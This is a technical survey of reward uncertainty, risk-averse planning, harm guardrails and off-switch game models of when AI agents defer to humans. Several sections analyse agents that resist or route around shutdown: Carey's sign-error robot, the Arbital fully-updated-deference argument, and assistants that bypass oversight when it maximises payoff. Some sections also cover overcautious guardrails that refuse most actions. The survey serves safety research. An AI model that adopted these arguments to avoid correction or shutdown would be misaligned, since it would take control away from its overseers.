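A delivery robot can cross a lawn or keep to the path. Crossing is worth 10 if the owner doesn't mind and −100 if she does, and keeping to the path is worth 0. The posterior probability that she minds is 1%, so the mean value of crossing is 8.9. The worst 10% of the posterior consists of the 1% in which she minds and another 9% in which she doesn't, so the CVaR of crossing is (−1 + 0.9)/0.1 = −1, and a robot that maximises CVaR keeps to the path.

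Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which turns the problem into a linear program that a laptop can solve for thousands of states. In one test, a factory must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Doing nothing is cheapest on average but occasionally very expensive. The policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 it sometimes replaces them in the two middle stages of ageing and always in the last. Intermediate values of λ led to slightly lower average return but much milder bad outcomes. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

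Brown and colleagues scored their policies on samples from the same distribution they had used for planning, so the tests show that the optimisation works but not whether it protects against a wrong posterior. They say the method "does not guarantee safety".

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the average over the worst share $q$ of the posterior equals the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying probabilities by at most $1/q$. In the lawn example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 10% gives a mean of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as the worst-10% average. A worst-10% rule therefore protects against a posterior that understates the probability of harm by up to a factor of ten.

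A wrong demonstrator model can easily produce larger errors. The observer who assumed β = 5 for a demonstrator with β = 1 assigned the true reward odds of about 1 to 80,000 after only 20 choices. If the owner's objection to the lawn had those odds, the robot would have to average over only the worst 0.014% of the posterior to keep to the path, and that share would shrink exponentially with more choices. A set of 2,000 posterior samples would also have only a 2.5% chance of including a reward with those odds.

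### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer the true reward from a reward function that a designer has written down. They treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, because she chose it with particular training environments in mind. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, the posterior for the true weights $w$ is

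$$P(w\mid\text{written reward})\propto\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where β measures how reliably she writes good rewards, and $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over the rewards she could have written.

Inverse Reward Design tests a cautious robot in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps contain dirt, grass and a target. The test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot to account for. The weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the posterior over that weight stays as wide as the prior. The robot samples rewards from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case result across those samples, which steers it away from lava. It entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements of each cell. Both robots did worse when the reward depended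 on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The method works here because the training data contain no evidence about lava. It would not help if misleading evidence had narrowed the posterior around a harmful reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer's errors are independent and leave systematic errors to later work. They also require a prior that gives weight to a reward close to the true one.

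Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point for the candidate rewards. Suppose going is worth 4 under one candidate reward and −1 under another, while staying is worth 0 under both. A worst-case planner stays. Subtracting 10 from both values under the first candidate doesn't change how that candidate ranks the two plans, but the worst cases become −6 for going and −10 for staying, so the planner goes. The subtraction doesn't affect an expected-reward planner, because it lowers the mean value of both plans equally. Potential shaping can cause the same reversal, so a worst-case planner's action can depend on an arbitrary choice between rewards that the demonstrations cannot distinguish.

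One remedy is to fix the value of staying put at zero under every candidate reward, which makes the robot stay when it is very unsure. In Lavaland, using the average behaviour in training as the reference worked better, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Brown and colleagues found that the reference also mattered in a gridworld where the single demonstration avoided red cells. The most cautious policy crossed a red cell when they measured total return, but avoided them all when they measured return relative to the demonstrator.

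### The worst case without a posterior

An analyst who distrusts the prior can drop it and consider every reward in the identified set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the decision $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ L(R,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards compatible with the feedback and $L$ is the loss if $R$ is the true reward. When the loss is regret, a constant added to one candidate's values cancels. The solution also comes with its own worst-case loss. If that is too large, the analyst knows that she needs more feedback.

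The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another for a given person. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that are consistent with the feedback and reports the midpoint. In a small simulated example with six pieces of feedback, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback did not establish which policy the person preferred. The estimate was 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have given an error of 1.64.

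Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a hard constraint on the reward, for example that the demonstrator's policy falls short of the optimum by at most $t$. They prove that the algorithm comes close to the best possible worst-case loss with a manageable amount of data, provided the true reward is in the set that satisfies these constraints. This assumes less than the Boltzmann model because it doesn't specify what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. But if her shortfall exceeds $t$, the constraint excludes the true reward and the guarantee no longer applies. A larger $t$ makes that less likely but also makes the answer less precise.

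### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is uncertain about how the world works but observes its rewards directly instead of inferring them from demonstrations. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches κ, then follows the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and hands over the decision if the mentor's value under those models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

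They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. A further theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and is not too complex to recognise. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\kappa}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model μ, and $c_E$ compares it with the prior of a twin model that is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict the data equally well, so the data cannot change their relative probabilities. If κ is high enough to keep the twin in the set, the agent expects no reward from causing $E$ and avoids it, without anyone having to specify $E$ in advance.

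The necessary κ can be very close to 100%. If the true model has a prior of 0.1% and the twin a hundredth of that, limiting the risk to 1% requires κ = 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a period before the agent takes over can raise the probability of the true model. If the true model has no prior probability at all, the bound gives no guarantee. The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models.

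### What a 1% threshold allows

A simpler rule sets a limit on the probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study guardrails that reject an action $a$ when this probability exceeds a threshold $C$. With a reward posterior, the basic version allows the action only if

$$\sum_R P(\text{harm}\mid a,R)\,P(R\mid D)\le C.$$

A threshold of 1% makes sense if a harmful act loses 99 times as much as a harmless one gains, since an act with a 1% chance of harm then breaks even.

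An agent that takes 1,000 acts, each with a stated probability of harm just under 1%, will do harm about 10 times if its posterior is calibrated. If the actual probability is 10%, it will do harm about 100 times. With a gain of 1 per harmless act and a loss of 99 per harmful one, it then loses about 9,000 where it expected to break even. A posterior that is modestly too narrow can cause this. Suppose harm means that a plan's value falls below some limit, and the posterior for that value is normal with the right centre. If its standard deviation is 55% of the correct one, a 10% risk is stated as 1%, yet its 90% intervals still contain the truth about 64% of the time.

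A stricter threshold can correct this kind of error, but to bring the actual risk down to 1%, the agent would have to act only when the stated risk was below about 1 in 80,000.

Abstaining from risky acts does not help when the posterior has ruled out the true reward. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 acts and refuses any whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. For 900 of the acts, the estimated and actual probabilities are both 0.5%. The other 100 all spill coffee because they tilt the cup, but the robot has no feature for tilt and estimates their risk at one in a million. With a threshold of 1%, it performs all 1,000 acts and about 105 do harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% makes it refuse the 900 sensible acts and still perform the 100 harmful ones.

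Bengio and colleagues also test a more cautious guardrail, which uses the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory instead of the average. They prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the true theory has enough prior probability relative to the plausibility cut-off. In their simulation, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, and a reward above a certain limit causes a fatal explosion. With a low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths but little reward. With a high cut-off, it rarely intervened. It then usually underestimated the risk of options with a 50% chance of exploding but often overestimated the risk of safer ones, so a check averaged over all actions could miss the underestimates.

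The threshold also applies to each choice separately. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because an agent that makes 25 choices with that risk has a 93% chance of dying. At 1% per choice, the chance is still 22%.

### Alarms that do not use the posterior's width

If the posterior may be confidently wrong, the agent needs some other reason to stop, such as seeing behaviour that is nearly impossible under its model. The observer who assumed β = 5 and considered only two candidates, a difference of 1 and no difference, became confident in no difference. Under that candidate, the chance of seeing the better option at least 73 times in 100 choices is about 1 in 430,000, so a simple check of predictions would detect the problem within 100 choices. A larger hypothesis space can make the mistake harder to notice. An observer who allows every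 possible difference infers 0.2, which predicts the same 73%, so the check finds nothing wrong.

Trinh and colleagues compare their regret bound with two stopping rules that ignore the posterior's width. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when its best policy has not changed over several of them, or, under the other rule, when that policy matches every action in a held-out set. Neither rule can detect a mistake that all the demonstrations share. The held-out rule is also too strict for a careless demonstrator. If she takes a wrong action one time in ten, even a perfect policy matches all 20 held-out actions only 12% of the time.

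The agent can also check for precedent directly. Cohen and Hutter mention an agent that takes only actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. This agent doesn't use a reward posterior, so errors in one can't mislead it. The approach suits small, stable environments, but in a complex one the same state hardly ever recurs, so the agent would almost never act.

### The price of refusing

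Caution can lose more value than it saves when harmful acts are rare. At the stakes above, an act with a 0.5% risk is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose one act in 1,000 is a hidden disaster that loses 99, and the other 999 carry the 0.5% risk. An alarm that always catches the disaster is worth having only if it stops fewer than about a fifth of the other acts. If 100 in 1,000 were disasters, the same alarm would be worth having even if it stopped every act.

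Some rules are more cautious than the evidence justifies. Hahami and colleagues show that subtracting a multiple of the variance can push a score below that of every model in an ensemble. For example, if eight models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. Subtracting twice the variance gives −2.9, which is below every model's score. In Lim's example, the official takes a new worst case after each trial result. Her average loss from always approving the policy rises with the trial's accuracy, from 0 for a useless trial to 1 for a perfect one, so better evidence makes her more reluctant to approve it.

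Refusing to act may not be safe either. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. In Lavaland, a worst-case planner would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer whether it has found gold or lava.

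## Models of when an uncertain agent defers to a human

A robot that can consult a human still has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision with one robot, one human and one proposed act. The robot can act immediately, disabling its off switch so that nobody can intervene; it can switch itself off; or it can announce the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

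Let $U$ be the value to the human of the robot's act, with switching the robot off worth 0. The human knows $U$. The robot shares her goal but has only a belief about $U$, such as a posterior inferred from her behaviour.

### The gain from waiting

A rational human allows the act exactly when $U$ is at least 0, so waiting yields $\max(U,0)$. A robot that decides alone can expect the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

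$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain Δ is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. Let $G=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected benefit and $L=\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected harm. Then $\mathbb{E}[U]=G-L$, and Δ is the smaller of $G$ and $L$. If the act has positive expected utility, the robot gains $L$ by deferring, which is the expected harm that the human would prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

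Suppose the robot's belief is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Acting is worth 0.5 and deferring is worth 0.698, so the gain is 0.198. If the human instead decides wrongly with probability ε, regardless of what is at stake, deferring is worth $(1-\varepsilon)G-\varepsilon L$. This exceeds the value of acting if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{G+L}=\frac{0.198}{0.896}\approx22\%.$$

A narrower belief with the same mean lowers this limit very quickly:

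| Standard deviation of the belief | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.073 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.698 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.542 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1 in 94 million |

Overconfidence removes the robot's incentive to defer. Suppose the correct standard deviation for an act's value is 1, the robot uses 0.1, and the human errs 10% of the time. Of 1,000 acts with an average value of 0.5, about 309 are harmful. Deferring would prevent 278 of these and block 69 good acts, raising the average value to 0.61. But the robot expects almost no harm, so it carries out all 1,000. It is no more inclined to defer on the harmful acts, because it holds the same belief about every act.

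Too much uncertainty also makes an agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves customers with different preferences and gets one noisy estimate from each. The average value was highest when the robot's standard deviation matched that of the correct posterior. A larger standard deviation made the robot more willing to wait but reduced the average value, and the loss was greater when the robot had to choose among several acts. They conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct" and an underconfident one "will be ineffective".

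### Humans who make mistakes

A robot that is certain of $U$ should defer only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For less extreme cases they use a Boltzmann-rational human, who allows the act with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. (They write β for the reciprocal of the coefficient used here.) With a normal belief of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

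$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the act, and the second is what the robot would lose if her decision were random.

The break-even point has a simple form. Take a positive mean, and compare a benefit of size $u$ with a harm of the same size. Before the human responds, the odds of the benefit against the harm are $e^{2\mu u/\sigma^2}$. Her objection multiplies these odds by $e^{-\beta u}$. If β is greater than $2\mu/\sigma^2$, then after an objection every harm is more probable than the equal benefit, and stopping is the better choice. Deferring therefore pays exactly when

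$$\beta>\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the agent's belief has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent defers only when the human's β is above 1. At β = 1 she decides wrongly about 31% of the time, which is more than the earlier limit of 22%, but most of her mistakes concern acts that matter little. If the standard deviation is 0.1, her β must be above 100.

The β required for a robot to defer grows with the square of the overconfidence. The earlier observer who counted 1,000 correlated steps as separate choices had a posterior for a reward difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.071, when it should have been 0.50. A robot choosing whether to pursue that reward would defer to anyone with a β above about 8 if it used the correct standard deviation. If it used hers, it would require a β of about 390 and would bypass a careful supervisor with a β of 20.

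The normal belief and the Boltzmann rule are not essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of human error. They treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, and show that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers. These are the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if harmful, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Their printed condition contains a misprint and could never hold, but their proof implies that acting beats deferring when

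$$G\times P(\text{she blocks a good act})>L\times P(\text{she blocks a harmful act}).$$

Under this rule, a robot defers to a human who is too permissive but not to one who objects too often. In the example with standard deviation 1, the robot gains by consulting a supervisor who never blocks a good act and catches only 20% of harmful ones. It loses by consulting one who catches every harmful act but blocks 30% of good ones, because the benefit she blocks (0.209) exceeds the harm she prevents (0.198).

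### Beliefs learned from preferences

The models so far give the robot its belief in advance. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn it. The human first sends a list of preferences, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot computes a posterior over her utility function. They prove that if the human's choices are noisy, deferring is never optimal for a robot that is certain of her utility, though uncertainty does not guarantee that deferring is optimal.

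They also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each. A robot that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used one of three approximate posteriors sometimes deferred, and the choice of approximation made little difference. A language-model reward model that returns only a single score resembles the first robot. But the researchers assume that both sides know the correct prior, and leave the effect of the prior to future work.

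Confidence is more of a problem when asking the human carries any penalty. Even with a small penalty, a robot that is certain of her utility will not defer to her, however rational she is. In the table above, a robot with a standard deviation of 1 would accept a penalty of up to 0.198 to consult a perfect human, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 would accept at most five billionths.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the signalling model to a robot that can block or cause its own shutdown, neither of which a safe robot should do.

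### Missing features and extra features

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a human who gives an order in every round. The robot treats her orders as evidence about her reward, then either obeys or takes the action that looks best under its estimate. With a correct model, a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational, and a less rational human can eventually gain more from its disobedience.

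With a wrong model, the robot can do worse than if it simply obeyed. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave robots too few or too many features and had them act on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward:

| Features in the robot's model | Obedience compared with the correct model | Value compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower | Can be lower |
| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher | Higher |

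A robot that considers too few features may disobey a correct order. Suppose it assumes that only the height of a cup matters, and that the cup's value rises or falls steadily with height. The best position is then always the highest or the lowest available. If a human orders the robot to hold the cup in between, perhaps because the cup stays level there, no reward in the robot's hypothesis space explains the order, so the robot disobeys. Adding features allows the robot to explain more orders, which is why Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many.

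A wrong β has no effect on the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated reward. It does affect a robot that uses the posterior mean, because β determines how much weight the robot gives an order relative to its prior. Suppose such a robot believes that an act's value is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the human orders it to stop. The robot stops under the break-even rule if it assumes β = 5, but continues if it assumes β = 0.5. Overestimating the human's reliability makes this robot more inclined to obey, at least for the first order, although it also makes inferences from demonstrations overconfident.

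The maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever any robot of this kind would. Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, it did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and equally well when they were not. The simulated humans were all Boltzmann-rational, so the experiments did not test the check with people who make systematic mistakes.

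### An uncertain robot that ignores the off switch

A wide posterior doesn't ensure deference if none of its candidate reward functions makes the act harmful. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a robot that chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. The human knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But one robot in ten has a programmer's sign error that makes it value the risky route at either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so that robot takes the risky route even when the human advises against it.

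The faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human advises, because both values it considers possible exceed 1. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which is enough to make the average value negative even when the advice is perfect. An off switch partway along the risky route doesn't help. The robot is uncertain about the value of continuing (standard deviation 26), but both possible values are above the 0 it would get by stopping, so it treats an order to shut down as a mistake.

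Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the programmer got the reward right, so that continuing is worth 2 or −50, and the robot assumes the human errs 1% of the time. The robot will ignore an order to stop if its prior odds for the harmful case are below about 1 to 2,500. The theorems on the value of deference assume a correct posterior, which neither of these robots has.

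Hard-coding the robot to stop on command restores a positive average value. The human recommends the safe route and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can find a way around it. Designers could reward the robot for shutting down, but Carey shows that a large reward makes the working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect to receive works if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the robot, and fails if avoiding it has even a slight benefit.

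Carey also describes an error that the check for missing features would miss. If the robot's model merges a good action and a bad one into a single category, the robot can predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the bad action. He proposes a small, separately verified module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The rest of the system would need some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even when the reward or the prior is wrong. Carey considers such a design feasible but doesn't construct one.

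### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a robot with a correct model may have good reason to bypass a rational human. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

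| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees, so the average value is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Under this policy, the user can infer from the question that the code is modern.

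Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant has no relevant information that the human lacks, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33.

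In these examples, bypassing the human maximises the stated payoff, so it is a problem only if that payoff omits something she cares about. Garber and colleagues think it often will, because a single payoff function may be unable to express complex preferences. An observer who sees an AI system avoid oversight therefore cannot conclude that its beliefs are miscalibrated or assume that its behaviour is good for the human.

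A robot may also fail to ask because it expects the human to let it proceed anyway. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket. Retrieving an item is worth 430 to the supervisor if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and would allow it even if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses. If they had agreed that a question means danger, she would have stopped it. The example depends partly on the game's rules, which let the robot proceed or ask but not refuse by itself.

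Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. In that game, the agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, without any built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Can uncertainty guarantee deference?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the original theorem relies on implausibly strong assumptions. One is that the robot can be sure of learning what the human prefers. Suppose an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel and believes that its value to the user is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while deferring to a perfectly reliable answer has an expected value of 40.5. If the answer misrepresents the user's preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. An error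 rate of 1.2% is plausible, because people may mishear a question, lie or deceive themselves.

The assistant would still have no reason to avoid hearing her answer if it could then act as it chose. At an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth therefore distinguishes learning from deferring. The value-of-information theorem gives an agent a reason to listen, but the off switch works only if the agent also complies when the human says no.

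The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that agents can prefer to avoid free information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes or use a range of probabilities instead of one. Lim's official illustrates this, because the official's worst-case loss from approving a policy rises with the accuracy of the trial. Designers might choose such decision rules to make an agent cautious, but doing so could weaken its reason to consult anyone. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own updating.

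Neth's most serious objection is that if human signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over rewards, which is presumably just as hard to specify as the right reward function. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write that function down. Neth concludes that little can be proved about safe behaviour from weak assumptions, and that more interesting guarantees need strong assumptions and so may not apply to real systems.

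There is a good argument for the off-switch game even if deference is not guaranteed. If the agent's beliefs are calibrated and the human's decisions are informative enough, the agent defers because deferring serves its own aim, so unlike Carey's faulty robots, it has no reason to look for a way around the switch. When a calibrated agent does not defer, as with the toddler in the car, the human is better off on average. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states the same two conditions, calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently rational human decisions, and adds that other sources of the same information can also weaken deference. The argument is sound for average outcomes, but Neth replies that one mistake could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible.

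The argument also requires the robot to judge correctly how likely an act is to be good after the human has objected to it, which a calibrated reward posterior does not guarantee. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposed acts are good and 50 are as harmful as the others are good, and the robot correctly gives each a 95% chance of being good. The human objects to 45 of the harmful acts and 15 of the good ones. If the robot mistakes her objections for random noise, it still gives the 60 vetoed acts a 95% chance of being good, when only 25% of them are. It would override her every time and carry out the 45 harmful acts she had tried to stop. A coverage test of the robot's beliefs before she responds would not reveal this error, but developers could detect it by having people carefully examine a sample of vetoed acts and count how many were good.

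## Whether deference survives once the agent has learned all it can

An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this makes uncertainty a poor basis for control. A capable agent would rather learn its target by observing people than let them stop it. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no reason of its own to defer to them.

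### The argument

Arbital describes an agent that believes its true target is one of three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$. It starts to pursue $U_1$, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, and concludes that the target must be $U_2$ or $U_3$, each equally likely. Suppose pursuing the right target is worth 100, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and pursuing a compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ is worth 50. If the agent shuts down, people will pursue their own goals, which are close enough to the true target to be worth 60.

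| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 |
| Switch to $U_2$, or to $U_3$ | 50 |
| Compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 50 |
| Shut down | 60 |
| Prevent the shutdown, find out which target is right, then pursue it | 100 |

If the agent can't investigate which target is right, it shuts down, even though it is better than people at pursuing any known target. Given that option, it resists shutdown when it has more than a 60% chance of identifying the right target.

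The general argument has five premises:

1. The agent maximises the expected value of a target it is uncertain about.
2. People's behaviour is evidence about the target. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to defer in the first place.
3. The agent can collect this evidence without letting people control it.
4. At some point, further evidence is not worth the effort of collecting it. From then on, the agent acts on the probability-weighted average of the remaining candidates, as if that average were a known target.
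5. The agent expects to achieve more by this standard than people would without it.

The agent will therefore eventually have no reason to obey. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist any shutdown that would prevent it from reaching that point.

The off-switch game avoids this conclusion by excluding the third premise. The human at the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. The fifth premise can also fail. *The Veto Variable* notes that an agent with a settled goal may still value oversight if it expects people to correct its mistakes in pursuing that goal.

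The agent in the example shuts down only because it expects people to act differently depending on which target is right. As Arbital points out, those differences would also reveal the target to an observer. If designers tried to preserve deference by giving the agent a target that it could not learn about from people's behaviour, they would therefore remove its reason to shut down.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on repeated versions of the off-switch game, gives a milder example. A robot proposes an act in the first of 100 rounds, and the human orders it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the act is harmful, but it has 99 rounds left and a second act to propose. If that act is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth 49.5 on average, so the robot idles instead of shutting down. Letting the human also say "wait" solves the problem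 if the robot interprets the shutdown order correctly, because the order then implies that the robot has nothing worthwhile to offer.

### Where learning ends

The harm from losing deference depends on where the posterior ends up.

| Posterior after all available evidence | Does the agent still ask? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the true reward | Not if asking has any cost | Harmless |
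| Concentrated on a wrong pseudo-true reward | No | Harmful when the two rewards favour different acts |
| Spread along unidentified directions | Only if an answer could change its decision | Depends on the prior |

When the agent has learned the true reward, people are better off if it acts alone than if it defers to their mistaken decisions. In the off-switch example where actions have a mean value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, an agent that knows each action's value averages 0.70 by acting alone and 0.61 by deferring to someone who decides wrongly 10% of the time.

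An agent that has converged to a wrong pseudo-true reward stops asking for the same reason, and its posterior is just as narrow. This can happen with the driver described earlier, who chooses routes in a hurry but brakes attentively. An assistant that assumes β = 5 for both infers that she cares more about a smooth ride than a fast route, when the opposite is true. After only 20 choices of each kind, its typical posterior puts the smooth ride ahead by 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. By the break-even rule for the off-switch game, it would then let her overrule it only if it assumed a β above about 15. It assumes 5, so it stops consulting her long before it has learned all it can.

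Her objections would still count as evidence, but after 1,000 choices of each kind, she would have to object about 190 times in a row before the assistant's best estimate favoured the fast route. After 10,000 of each, it would take about 1,900 objections in a row.

If the posterior remains wide, the agent has a reason to ask only if an answer could change what it does. In the same example, when the agent doesn't know an act's value, the same posterior width is compatible with different values of asking: 0.198 if the answer would reveal the act's value exactly, 0.042 if it would resolve a quarter of the variance, and zero if it would resolve none.

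An assistant planning for a new location of the café cannot tell from the commuter's walks whether she likes the canal path or the café, but she could say, so it should ask her. Asking would not help an agent that is unsure whether people pursue their values or the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanation predicts the same answers to every question, so no answer changes the odds between the two explanations. The agent would act on its posterior mean, which depends on the prior odds between them. If the prior is wrong, the agent can do harm while remaining very uncertain.

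### Is uncertainty to blame?

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley promotes designs based on uncertainty, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute is sceptical of them. The post describes a hypothetical agent that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. The agent asks, learns that the colour is red, and makes red paperclips against everyone's wishes.

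Russell objects that this agent's prior gives zero probability to what people actually want. In his view, the example only repeats the familiar point that an agent with a fixed goal resists shutdown. The same reply applies to the example with three targets. If people's real goal is one of the three and the agent identifies it, its disobedience gives them 100 instead of 60.

Russell is right that uncertainty does not cause the harm, since an agent certain of a wrong goal from the start would be no safer. But giving the true reward some prior probability is not enough to prevent that harm, because a wrong demonstrator model can still lead the agent to rule out that reward. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* likewise attributes the problem to a wrong model of human behaviour or a wrong prior over values. The commenter argues that human irrationality does little harm if the agent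 knows exactly what form it takes.

Yudkowsky expects misspecification, and thinks any learning rule people can now state would converge to an average far from human values. Many researchers who want agents to accept correction also expect misspecification, and they want correction to work despite it. For them, a defence that assumes a correct prior and demonstrator model omits the case where people would most need the off switch. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce an agent nobody needed to stop, but if the designers left out one line of that rule, the agent would not let them put it back.

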